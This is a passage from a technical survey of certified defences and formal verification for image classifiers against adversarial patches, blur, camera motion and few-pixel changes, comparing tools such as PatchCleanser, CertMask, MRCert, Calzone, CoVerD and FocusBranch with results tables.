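Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. With the defence running, accuracy on unaltered signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The improvement is real, but the starting figures understate PatchCleanser's performance, because Xiang and colleagues also train their networks on pictures with hidden squares, a technique called Cutout, and the baseline networks here had no such training. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once per setting.

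Choosing the hidden areas more carefully helps on photographs too. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked for the masks that most harm the network's predictions. Trying all 666 combinations for every training picture would take too long. Their method, Greedy Cutout, finds the most harmful single mask and then the most harmful second mask to add to it, which takes 71 runs of the network. A faster version starts with larger masks and needs about 25. For a patch covering 3% of an ImageNet picture, Greedy Cutout raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3%.

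Training can't help when the masks hide the object completely. Saha and colleagues found such pictures among those that failed the test, and noted that this set of masks can't certify them. Using more, smaller masks reduces the problem but takes more runs. For a 3% patch, a grid of nine masks needs 45 runs, with each mask 100 by 100 pixels, while a grid of 36 masks needs 666 runs, with each mask 69 by 69.

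### Results on ImageNet

The table compares defences against one square patch that covers 2% of an ImageNet image, or about 32 by 32 pixels. Some of the newer figures come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and others from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). VOT is a smoothing defence built on a vision transformer, and PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser.

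| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Reported certified accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | Xiang and colleagues |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | Xiang and colleagues |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | Xiang and colleagues |
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | Zhou and colleagues |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | Xiang and colleagues |
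| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 82.4% | 64.9% | Lyu and colleagues |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% | Lyu and colleagues |

The vision transformer that Xiang and colleagues used for PatchCleanser has an accuracy of 84.8% without a defence. Masking therefore lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by about one percentage point, far less than bands or small receptive fields do. For a smaller patch of 16 by 16 pixels, Zhou and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 63.5% for PatchCURE and 50.9% for VOT.

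CertMask has the highest figure, but it isn't clear that this is a certified accuracy. Lyu and colleagues use only one round of masks, arranged so that at least six hide any given patch. If all the masked pictures get the same label, the classifier returns it. If not, it returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if no label does. The paper's four theorems prove that the masks cover every patch often enough, but not that this voting rule returns the correct label.

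The rule can fail even if the network classifies the unaltered picture correctly under every mask. For a 2% patch, the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a picture of a dog. The network outputs "dog" under the six masks that hide the patch and under a seventh that hides all but one row of it. It outputs "cat" under the other 1,169. No label appears exactly six times, so the classifier returns "cat". A mask that hides nearly the whole patch could easily restore the correct label in this way.

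One round of masks is enough to detect an attack, because the classifier's predictions differ between masks that hide the patch and masks that don't. Xiang and colleagues tested Minority Reports, a defence that only raises an alarm in such cases, and certified up to 74.3% of pictures for the same patch size. This is close to CertMask's 75.5%, perhaps because both defences use a single round of masks. Unless someone proves that CertMask's voting rule works, the best certified accuracy in the table is the 64.9% for PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout.

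The defences also differ greatly in speed. Xiang and colleagues measured the time to classify one ImageNet picture:

| Defence | Time per picture |
|---|---|
| BagCert | 0.014 seconds |
| PatchGuard | 0.044 seconds |
| PatchCleanser, fastest setting | 0.079 seconds |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 0.67 seconds |
| Derandomized smoothing | 4.7 seconds |

In its fastest setting, PatchCleanser uses fewer and larger masks, and its certified accuracy falls to 44.3%. CertMask's single round is supposed to save time, but its 1,176 masks require more runs than the 666 in a complete two-mask test. Certification takes longer than classification because it requires testing every pair of masks. According to Zhou and colleagues, PatchCleanser needs 38 to 40 hours for the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set, or just under three seconds per picture.

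### Pictures with several labels

A multi-label classifier should report every kind of object in a picture, such as the dog, bicycle and people in a street scene. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends patch certificates to such classifiers by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It applies PatchCleanser to each question and counts how many of the answers are certain to stay correct. The classes don't need separate runs, because one run of the network on a masked picture gives the answers for every class.

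Counting each class separately can be too pessimistic. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog and the bicycle from the classifier, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three classes passes the test on its own, but a single patch can't be in both places, so the classifier will always detect at least one of them. Jacob and colleagues therefore record the positions at which each class is vulnerable and look for the position where the most classes fail together.

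They measure performance by average precision, which summarises precision at different levels of recall. Precision is the share of reported objects that are in the picture, and recall is the share of objects in the picture that the classifier reports. The table gives results for a patch covering about 2% of the picture. MS-COCO has 80 classes and PASCAL VOC has 20.

| Average precision | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC |
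|---|---|---|
| Without defence, unaltered pictures | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| With defence, unaltered pictures | 85.3% | 92.6% |
| Certified for one patch | 44.9% | 56.0% |

On MS-COCO, accounting for the patch's position raised the certified figure from 41.8% to 44.9%. These percentages aren't comparable with the certified accuracies on ImageNet because they are not shares of images. The gap between ordinary and certified performance is large partly because many objects in MS-COCO are small enough for a mask to hide easily.

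### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the entire defended classifier, including the masks and the voting rule. It does not hold for the network alone, which may be as easy to fool as before. A window check with a verifier, by contrast, proves something about the network itself.

The guarantee also assumes a maximum patch size. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for patches of 112 by 112. The test depends only on the masks, so a defender who plans for 64 by 64 patches certifies about 46% of pictures even if the real patches are only half as wide. If the real patch is larger than assumed, it may not fit under any mask, and the proof no longer applies.

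Most published figures are for one square patch. Xiang and colleagues also considered every rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, from a thin line across the whole width to a nearly square patch. Six mask shapes are enough to cover them all. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8% for these rectangles, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square. It was 45.8% for two separate 1% squares, compared with 63.2% for one square with the same total area. For two patches, the network must be correct under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, this would mean 66,711 different combinations, instead of 666 for one patch.

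The two-mask test certifies labelled pictures that are known to be unaltered. In use, a classifier receives unlabelled pictures that may already contain a patch. The test could use the network's own label instead, but Zhou and colleagues prove that the test always fails if a patch has changed the label of a certified picture. When a mask hides the patch, the network returns the original label, which differs from the new one. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label for such a picture, but it can't certify that the label is correct.

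Their own defence, MRCert, can certify some of these cases by testing combinations of up to four masks. It assumes that each picture is either unaltered or contains a single patch of limited size. If the network gives the correct label for the original picture under every combination of four masks, MRCert can certify both the original and every patched version. On ImageNet, 38.7% of pictures met this condition for 16 by 16 patches and 15.6% for 32 by 32 patches. In a test with real 16 by 16 patch attacks, MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the pictures whose label the patch had changed, while PatchCURE could certify none. But MRCert's ordinary certified accuracy for 32 by 32 patches is 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE.

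## What a passed or failed window check implies for other perturbations

A proof that a classifier keeps its label on every picture in a perturbation set also covers every subset of that set. A counterexample in the set is also a counterexample for every larger set that contains the first. Both inferences require that the classifier and the original picture stay the same.

When one set of perturbations contains another, a proof for the smaller set leaves the rest of the larger set unchecked, and a counterexample in the larger set may lie outside the smaller one. An undecided check of either set implies nothing about the other.

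The table applies this rule to a complete check of one picture with k by k windows at every position, where each pixel in the window may take any value from 0 to 1.

| Other perturbation | Window proof implies | Window counterexample implies |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller windows | Proved | Nothing, unless its changed pixels fit inside a smaller window |
| Irregular shapes that fit inside the window | Proved | Nothing, unless its changed pixels fit inside the shape |
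| Larger windows | Nothing | Refuted |
| Two k by k windows at once | Nothing | Refuted |
| L0 with t = k² | Nothing | Refuted |
| L-infinity with limit epsilon | Nothing | Refuted only if no pixel moves by more than epsilon |
| Whole-image brightness or blur | Nothing | Nothing |

A counterexample for one window also refutes robustness to two windows, because the second window can keep its original contents. It also refutes L0 robustness, because a window contains exactly k² pixels. *Sparse-RS* (2020), a collection of attacks that change few pixels, accordingly treats patches as one type of sparse attack. In the last row, the two sets normally share only the original picture. They may share more if the picture is blank apart from a small spot, because a blur may then change only pixels that fit inside a window.

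The L-infinity row changes if the window check limits each pixel's change to epsilon. Every altered picture then belongs to the L-infinity set, so any counterexample also refutes L-infinity robustness. Goyal and Dutta describe their occlusion with independent pixels as based on the L-infinity norm, but their formula limits each pixel's new value, rather than its change, to between −epsilon and epsilon. With epsilon = 0.1, a white pixel inside the window has to fall from 1 to 0.1 or less, so a counterexample with such a pixel wouldn't refute L-infinity robustness at 0.1.

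A passed window check covers an irregular shape only if the shape fits inside the window. Chiang and colleagues took networks trained to withstand square patches and computed new certificates for other shapes with about the same number of pixels. On MNIST with 25 pixels, they certified 59.7% of pictures for squares, 55.2% for parallelograms, 53.6% for diamonds and 32.4% for straight lines. With four pixels, the figure was slightly higher for lines (92.5%) than for squares (91.6%). The training generalises to other shapes, whereas Chiang and colleagues write that the certificate does. A 25-pixel line doesn't fit inside a 5 by 5 window, so the certificate for squares doesn't cover it and each line needed its own proof.

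### Why windows and faint noise are separate tests

Some simple classifiers show that the "nothing" entries in the table can't be improved. One example is a linear classifier, whose margin is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Suppose its margin on one 28 by 28 picture is 1.0, and moving any one pixel across its full range can lower the margin by 0.2. Moving a pixel by 0.01 of that range can then lower it by 0.002.

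| Change | Fall in the margin | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|
| All four pixels of a 2 by 2 window | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Five scattered pixels | 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 | 0 |
| Six scattered pixels | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | −0.2 |
| All 784 pixels by 0.01 each | 784 × 0.002 = 1.568 | −0.568 |

Every 2 by 2 window passes the check, but changing five scattered pixels brings the image to the decision boundary, and changing a sixth changes the label. Changing every pixel by 0.01, which is less than three of the 256 grey levels, also changes the label.

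A picture can also fail the window check and pass the L-infinity check, so neither result implies the other. Suppose four adjacent pixels have a weight of 0.3 each and all others have a weight of zero, again with a margin of 1.0. Changing those four pixels, which fit in one window, can lower the margin by 1.2, so the picture fails the window check. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.1 lowers the margin by at most 4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.12, so the picture passes that check with a margin of 0.88. It would still pass at epsilon = 0.8.

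For linear classifiers the reason is easy to write down. Let d_i be the most that pixel i can lower the margin when it moves across its full range, and suppose that every pixel starts at the end of its range from which it can do this. The worst falls in the margin are then:

- for windows, the largest sum of d_i within any one window
- for L0, the sum of the t largest d_i, wherever they are
- for L-infinity, epsilon times the sum of all d_i.

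A window check is therefore hard to pass for a classifier that relies on a few neighbouring pixels, while faint noise does more damage to one that relies a little on every pixel. In the first example, noise of 0.01 does as much damage as changing 7.84 pixels across their full range. On a larger picture with the same weights, the same noise would do more damage, but changing a 2 by 2 window would not.

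### Two windows at once

With a linear classifier, the effects of two separate windows simply add up. If the worst window lowers the margin by 0.4, two windows can lower it by at most 0.8, so a margin of 1.0 is enough to withstand both. Neural networks offer no such guarantee. Let p and q be two black pixels in opposite corners of the picture, and let the margin be

0.5 − ReLU(p + q − 1).

If only p turns white, the ReLU receives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the margin stays at 0.5. The same happens if only q turns white. But if both turn white, the ReLU outputs 1 and the margin falls to −0.5. This network passes the check for every window too small to contain both pixels. The margin stays at 0.5 throughout those checks, so their results don't reveal the failure.

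Checking all pairs of windows is much more work than checking single windows, because the 576 positions of a 5 by 5 window on an MNIST digit form 165,600 pairs, each with up to 50 free pixels. *Sparse-PGD* (2024), which describes an attack on small sets of pixels, treats changes to several 3 by 3 patches as a separate class of perturbation and limits the number of patches. Five patches that don't overlap contain 45 pixels.

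### An upper bound for scattered pixels

Every change inside a k by k window is also a change to at most k² pixels. For a given classifier and test set, the share of pictures that are robust to changes within any single k by k window is therefore an upper bound on the share that are robust to changes to any k² pixels. If 30% of pictures have a counterexample in some 3 by 3 window, at most 70% can be robust to changes to any nine pixels. The 70% includes pictures that the check left undecided, since they may be robust.

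The true share may be far below this bound. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 1.0 on a picture and only four non-zero weights, each 0.3, at pixels far apart. A 2 by 2 window contains at most one of these pixels, so the margin never falls below 0.7 and the picture passes. Changing all four pixels at once lowers the margin to −0.2. If every test picture were like this one, the bound would be 100% and the true share would be zero.

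A window proof guarantees L0 robustness for t = 1, because a single changed pixel always fits inside a window. It doesn't guarantee robustness for larger t unless the window is as large as the picture, because two changed pixels can be in opposite corners. Those cases need the methods in the next section, which prove L0 robustness directly.

The upper bound holds only if both shares refer to the same classifier. Chiang and colleagues trained separate networks for 2 by 2 windows and for any four pixels. They certified 91.5% of MNIST digits for the windows and 90.8% for any four pixels, even though they call attacks on scattered pixels much stronger. The small difference therefore doesn't show that scattering the pixels hardly matters. The window figure is also an average over three networks, while the other is for a single fully connected network.

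### When the window is the real threat

A small area of arbitrary pixels fairly describes what can go wrong in some applications. For example, a sticker on a road sign or a spot of dirt on a lens changes one area of the picture in ways that are hard to predict.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether protection against faint noise also helps against stickers. They trained networks to recognise American traffic signs in 32 by 32 pixel pictures and simulated stickers on 40 stop signs. The table gives the share of stop signs that the networks still recognised after 1,000 steps of the attack.

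| Training | Stop signs recognised |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% |
| Against noise of up to 16 grey levels on every pixel | 42.5% |
| With random noise, followed by a vote over noisy copies | 62.5% |
| Against one 7 by 7 rectangle with almost arbitrary contents | 90.5% |

Training against noise worked against noise but gave little protection against stickers. A network trained with the same setting kept an accuracy of 86.8% on all traffic signs when an attack could change every pixel by up to 8 levels.

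These figures come from attacks, so a stronger attack might lower them. The attack that Wu and colleagues used in training first finds the position where a plain grey rectangle does the most harm, trying only every second pixel, and then optimises the contents at that position alone. Another position might do more harm once the contents can vary freely.

The stickers on the stop signs were several small rectangles, so a proof for one small window wouldn't cover them. A window large enough to contain them all would, but it would also allow changes to the pixels between the stickers. The same problem arises with another attack in the study, which uses a pattern printed on the frame of a pair of glasses to fool face recognition. The frame covers only 6.5% of the picture but spans much of the face. If a check with a window of that width fails, the counterexample may depend on changes to the eyes,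 which the frame leaves visible. Checking the exact shape of the frame avoids this, and needs no new method because a verifier can let any chosen set of pixels vary.

Window size also matters. Wu and colleagues trained a face recognition network against rectangles covering about 10% of the picture, then attacked it with square patches. It recognised 97.8% of faces with a 10% patch, 97.2% with a 15% patch, 81.2% with a 20% patch and 24.2% with a 25% patch. Good results at one size can extend to slightly larger patches and then drop sharply, so a proof for one window size shouldn't be used to estimate robustness at larger sizes.

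Whether a 1 by 1 window is the right size for a dead sensor pixel depends on what happens between the sensor and the network. If software shrinks a photograph from 224 by 224 to 32 by 32 pixels by averaging 7 by 7 blocks, a dead pixel changes one of the network's inputs by at most 1/49, or about 0.02, so a full-range check is much stricter than necessary. In a colour camera, software usually fills in missing colours from neighbouring sensor cells, so one dead cell can affect several pixels, and the window has to be larger. Several dead pixels in different places are an L0 perturbation.

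Physical objects may also change pixels outside the window. A bright sticker can make a camera shorten its exposure, which darkens the rest of the picture, and a dirty lens can scatter light across the whole image. A slightly larger window can contain an occlusion that lies between pixels, but it can't contain these effects.

In other cases the window is only a convenience. Someone worried about sensor noise may check windows because a verifier can't handle noise on the whole picture. A counterexample is still useful, particularly if the check limits each pixel to the same epsilon as the noise, because it then also refutes robustness to the noise. But a proof for every window doesn't settle whether the classifier is robust to noise on the whole picture.

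### Few free numbers, but the whole picture changes

Restricting changes to a small area can make a proof computationally feasible, and so can letting the whole picture change in a way that depends on very few numbers. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, which examines a prototype classifier from Airbus. The classifier takes grey-scale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, filmed from aircraft on the ground, and labels them as aircraft, vehicle, person or none of these. It has roughly 8,000 ReLUs and labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly.

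They defined three kinds of change:

- Brightness adds the same number b, between −β and β, to every pixel.
- Contrast turns each pixel value x into μ + c(x − μ), where μ is fixed at 0.2585 and c lies between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.
- Noise is an L-infinity perturbation with limit epsilon.

A brightness or contrast change has one free number, while noise has 1,024. An extra layer in front of the classifier again computes the altered picture, so Marabou can search over the brightness value b or the contrast value c.

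| Change | Pictures | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, β = 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 |
| Brightness, β = 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 1,145 | 241 | 901 |
| Noise, epsilon = 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 |
| Noise, epsilon = 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 |

The brightness and noise results leave out 48 pictures whose analysis took too long. Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. At equal limits, every classifier is at least as vulnerable to noise as to the other two, so only the size of the gap is informative about this one. Adding 0.1 to every pixel is one of the changes that noise of 0.1 allows, so a picture that withstands the noise must also withstand the brightness change. The same is true of contrast with γ = 0.1, which moves no pixel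 by more than 0.075.

At epsilon = 0.05, the size of the gap is uncertain. Of the pictures tested, 235 were proved robust and 325 have counterexamples. The other 537 are undecided, presumably because the verifier ran out of time, so the share of robust pictures could be anywhere from 21% to 70%. The result is much clearer at 0.1, where 829 pictures have counterexamples and so at most 24% are robust, compared with 98% for brightness.

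A linear example shows how the gap can become so large. Suppose half of the 1,024 pixels have a weight of 0.2, the other half have a weight of −0.2, and all pixel values lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Adding 0.1 to every pixel raises the margin by 10.24 through the first half and lowers it by 10.24 through the second, so the margin stays the same. Noise of 0.1 can move each pixel in the direction that lowers the margin, reducing it by 20.48 in total.

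Elboher and colleagues also used the subset rule to save time in getting results for every combination of five noise limits and six brightness limits. If a picture has a counterexample at one combination, it also has one wherever both limits are at least as large. A proof at one combination also holds wherever neither limit is larger. The program therefore searched for the border between combinations with counterexamples and those with proofs instead of checking them all. It ran 13,231 queries and deduced the remaining 59% of the results.

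A binary search can find the largest window, from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15, that a picture withstands. It starts with 8 by 8, moves to 12 by 12 if the picture passes or 4 by 4 if it fails, and keeps halving the range. This takes four complete checks instead of 15, as long as none of them ends undecided.

### Blur and camera motion

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) verified networks against blurring, sharpening and camera shake, using a single number to set the strength of each effect. Their largest network, a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, is far bigger than those in the OccRob window experiments. For a box blur, which averages each 3 by 3 block, they proved 32 of 50 CIFAR-10 pictures robust at every strength up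 to the maximum and found counterexamples for the other 18.

They compared this with an older method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, designed to cover every 3 by 3 averaging rule at once. It lets each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The resulting set contains every strength of box blur, except possibly at the border, but also many pictures that no blur would produce. The verifier found a counterexample in this set for each of the 50 pictures. However, 32 of the 50 withstand box blur, so treating these results as evidence about box blur would have meant wrongly rejecting them.

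It isn't always obvious which sets contain which. A blur check up to strength 0.6 includes everything up to 0.4, so the number of proofs can't increase as the limit rises. With the 3 by 3 blur, it fell from 46 at strength 0.2 to 32 at full strength. But a 7 by 7 blur check doesn't include the 5 by 5 blur, because each averages over a different block. At strength 0.6, Brückner and Lomuscio proved 35 pictures robust to the 5 by 5 blur and 38 to the 7 by 7 blur. Complete full-range window checks of these sizes can't prove more pictures robust for the larger window, because it contains the smaller one.

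Camera motion is even less like faint noise or a change confined to a small window. If a white stroke on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels along its edge turn from black to white. An L-infinity set needs epsilon = 1 to include this change, and then it includes every possible picture. The changed pixels also run the whole length of the stroke, so they rarely fit inside a small window.

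In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how each pixel changes as the camera turns or moves in front of a flat scene. They enclose each pixel's values between piecewise-linear functions of the camera's movement and pass these bounds to a verifier. They proved robustness to sideways turns of up to 5 degrees for 25 of 100 MNIST pictures, 7 of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and none of 100 traffic signs. On MNIST, they proved 76 pictures robust to turns up to 1 degree and none to turns up to 10 degrees.

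They also tested a different network from the Airbus classifier, one that decides whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft. It had not been trained for robustness. Only 16% of its pictures passed for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, and only 1% passed for rotations of 1 degree.

The unverified pictures haven't necessarily failed, although Durand and colleagues interpret the low figures as weaknesses of the networks. The verifier lets each pixel vary between its two bounds, so its set also contains pictures that no camera movement could produce, and a counterexample may be one of them. Also, 178 of the 600 traffic-sign checks, which covered six kinds of movement, ran out of time. To refute robustness to camera motion, one would have to find a specific angle or shift, compute the resulting picture and show that the network mislabels it.

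## Extending the proof from windows to scattered pixels

Proofs over small sliding windows don't cover changes to pixels that are far apart, such as two in opposite corners. But the free pixels in a proof don't have to be adjacent, so in principle a verifier could run one proof for each set of t pixels. With t = 5, a 28 by 28 picture has about 2.4 × 10^12 such sets. At a thousand proofs per second, checking them all would take 77 years.

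Checking larger sets of pixels reduces the number of proofs. If no change to a set of 25 pixels can switch the label, then by the subset rule no change to any five of them can. The verifier therefore has to check a collection of larger sets such that every group of t pixels lies inside at least one of them.

### Covering designs

Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. It consists of sets of k points, called blocks, chosen so that every group of t points lies inside at least one block. The smallest good example has seven points, k = 3 and t = 2:

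```
1 2 3    1 4 5    1 6 7    2 4 6    2 5 7    3 4 7    3 5 6
```

Seven points form 21 pairs, and each pair appears in one of these triples. Fewer than seven triples could not cover all 21 pairs, because each triple contains only three. If the points are pixels and a verifier proves that no change within any of the seven triples can switch the label, then no change to any two of the pixels can switch it. For instance, the proof for the triple 2 5 7 covers a change to pixels 2 and 7, because it includes the cases where pixel 5 keeps its original value.

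The same counting gives a minimum for larger pictures. A block of k pixels contains C(k, t) groups of t pixels, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t things from k. A picture with n pixels therefore needs at least C(n, t)/C(k, t) blocks. For 784 pixels and t = 5, the minimum falls quickly as the blocks grow:

| Pixels per block | Minimum number of blocks |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 9.7 billion |
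| 25 | 45.9 million |
| 50 | 1.15 million |
| 100 | 32,369 |

Known designs usually need more blocks than this. Verification also fails more often on large blocks, since changing 60 pixels in a block of 100 free pixels may switch the label even if no change to five pixels can.

### Calzone: try large sets and split the failures

Calzone, a verifier published in 2023, looks for the block size that gives the lowest total time. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, describe how it works:

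1. Draw random sets of pixels of many sizes and try to prove each with bound propagation, letting every pixel in the set take any value. Record how often the proof succeeds at each size and how long it takes.
2. From these estimates, calculate which block size to start with and which smaller size to use when a block fails.
3. Cover the picture with blocks of the starting size and try to prove each one.
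4. Cover each failed block with smaller blocks, again so that every group of t pixels lies inside at least one, and try those.
5. If a block has shrunk to t pixels and still fails, pass it to mixed-integer programming.

The calculation in step 2 compares the time a large block can save with the time lost if the proof for that block fails. Suppose t = 2, and a proof takes 0.01 seconds for a block of either seven or three pixels. Proving the seven triples takes 0.07 seconds. If the verifier tries all seven pixels together first and succeeds with probability p, the expected time is 0.01 + (1 − p) × 0.07 seconds, assuming that the triples never fail. Trying the large block first saves time on average if p is above 1/7, or about 14%. Calzone compares whole sequences of block sizes in this way using dynamic programming, which finds the best plan for small blocks first and reuses the results for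 larger ones.

A poor estimate can slow the check, but it can't invalidate a proof, because every group of t pixels still lies inside some proved block.

Calzone was tested for up to five pixels. It typically took a few minutes per picture, and a few hours in the hardest cases. Giving the whole problem to mixed-integer programming was already impractical on the same networks at three pixels.

### CoVerD: blocks of different sizes

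CoVerD, the 2024 tool by Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, starts from better coverings. Finite geometry, which studies spaces with a limited number of points, provides very efficient ones, including the seven triples above. But these exist only for certain numbers of points, and a picture's pixel count is rarely one of them.

One can take a geometry with too many points and delete the surplus. Deleting point 7 from the example leaves

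```
1 2 3    1 4 5    1 6    2 4 6    2 5    3 4    3 5 6
```

These blocks still cover all 15 pairs of the remaining six points. They no longer have equal sizes, so they don't form a covering design in the strict sense, but a verifier can check blocks of either size. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues call their version of such a collection a covering verification design.

Building all of the many candidate geometries would take a lot of time and memory, so the tool uses a formula to predict the mean and spread of each one's block sizes. In the example, each block had three points and six of the seven points remain, so the mean size is 3 × 6/7, or about 2.57. The tool combines the predicted sizes with sampled success rates and proof times to pick the most promising geometry, then generates its blocks as needed. It splits failed blocks as Calzone does.

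In one example run, CoVerD used 292,561 blocks and took 23.5 minutes. That number equals 1 + 23 + 23² + 23³ + 23⁴, the number of blocks in a geometry where any four points share a block. On a 28 by 28 picture, the blocks vary in size and have 34 pixels on average. If every block had exactly 34 pixels, a covering would need at least 337,000 blocks. Unequal sizes help because larger blocks cover disproportionately many groups of four pixels. For example, a block of 44 pixels contains almost three times as many such groups as a block of 34.

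CoVerD reduced the average verification time by a factor of up to 5.1 compared with Calzone. It also extended the checks to six pixels, with a limit of five hours per picture. Later work reused eight networks from these tests, which had between 1,000 and 34,688 units. Five classified digits from MNIST, two classified clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and one classified pictures from CIFAR-10.

Both tools still prove more than necessary. They verify a block of 34 pixels with all 34 free to change, although at most four can change at once. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses this limit to tighten the bounds. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and each of the 34 pixels can lower it by 0.05. The ordinary proof counts all 34 effects, which total 1.7, so it fails. The new proof counts only the four largest, which total 0.2, so it succeeds.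 On CoVerD's hardest tests, the tighter bounds made verification between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

### FocusBranch: limiting how many changes fall outside a set

A block in Calzone or CoVerD must contain every changed pixel. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Each subproblem, called a node, has a focus set S and a level l. The node covers all changes to at most t pixels of which at most t − l lie outside S.

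Suppose a picture has eight pixels, t = 4, the focus set is {1, 3, 7, 8} and the level is 2. Changing pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 is allowed because only two of them, 5 and 6, lie outside the focus set, but changing pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 is not allowed because three of them, 2, 4 and 5, lie outside it.

At level 0 there is no restriction, so a single node covers the whole problem. At level t, all changed pixels must be in the focus set, as in CoVerD. The levels in between can save a lot of work. For t = 5 on a 28 by 28 picture, a node with the focus set {p, q} and level 2 covers all 79 million groups of five pixels that include both p and q, so one successful bound verifies them all.

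If the bound fails, FocusBranch splits the node in one of two ways:

- A focus set with more than l pixels is replaced by smaller sets that cover all its groups of l pixels. The node above becomes three nodes with the focus sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, which together contain every pair from {1, 3, 7, 8}. The level stays at 2.
- A focus set with exactly l pixels gains one pixel, and the level rises by one. The node with the focus set {1, 3} and level 2 becomes six nodes at level 3, one for each of the other six pixels.

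In both cases, the new nodes together cover exactly the same altered pictures as the old one. The tool can also discard many nodes without computing a bound. For example, the node for {1, 3, 5} at level 3 needs no proof if the node for {1, 3}, {1, 5} or {3, 5} at level 2 has already passed. Once a focus set has t pixels at level t, the tool can't split the node either way, so it uses mixed-integer programming to decide the case. Only 7.4% of the successful proofs needed this step. FocusBranch is complete, given a correct and complete solver and enough time.

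### Computing the bound without listing the pixels

Linear bound propagation gives a lower bound on the margin that is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. To find its minimum over a node, FocusBranch calculates the most that each pixel can lower this sum, adding up the three channels in colour images. It then picks the l pixels in the focus set with the largest effects, and the t − l pixels with the largest effects among all those left, inside or outside the focus set.

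For the eight-pixel example, suppose the weighted sum is 0.80 on the original picture and the pixels can lower it by these amounts:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With no restriction, the worst four pixels are 2, 4, 5 and 6. They lower the sum by 0.90, which leaves a bound of −0.10, so the proof fails. In the node, two of the four pixels must come from the focus set {1, 3, 7, 8}. The worst choice is then 1, 7, 2 and 4, which lower the sum by 0.73. This leaves a bound of 0.07, so the proof succeeds.

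This minimum is exact for a weighted sum, but a network's margin isn't one. FocusBranch also has to bound the hidden units. It selects the worst pixels for each unit by the same method, but these pixels may differ from unit to unit. The combined bound can be too low when no single change has the worst effect on every unit at once.

### Choosing a plan by sampling

FocusBranch can start at any level from 0 to t. It first samples nodes with focus sets of different sizes at each level and measures how often their bounds succeed and how long they take. From this it estimates the total time for each starting level, including later splits, and chooses the fastest plan.

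The starting level depends mainly on the type of network. For fully connected networks, verification usually starts below level t, where one success can settle millions of pixel groups. For convolutional networks, it nearly always starts at level t. Each unit in their early layers depends on only a few pixels, so even one or two changes that may fall anywhere can affect it strongly, which makes the bounds at lower levels too loose to be useful.

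### Results for three to six pixels

Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with the version of CoVerD that uses the tighter bounds of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen. They tested 13 networks, using 100 pictures for each of 11 networks and ten for each of the other two. The 11 networks, six fully connected and five convolutional, classify MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing. Both tools had 30 minutes per picture on a server with four H100 graphics processors. The table gives the combined results for the 11 networks.

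| Pixels that may change | Candidate instances | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by improved CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

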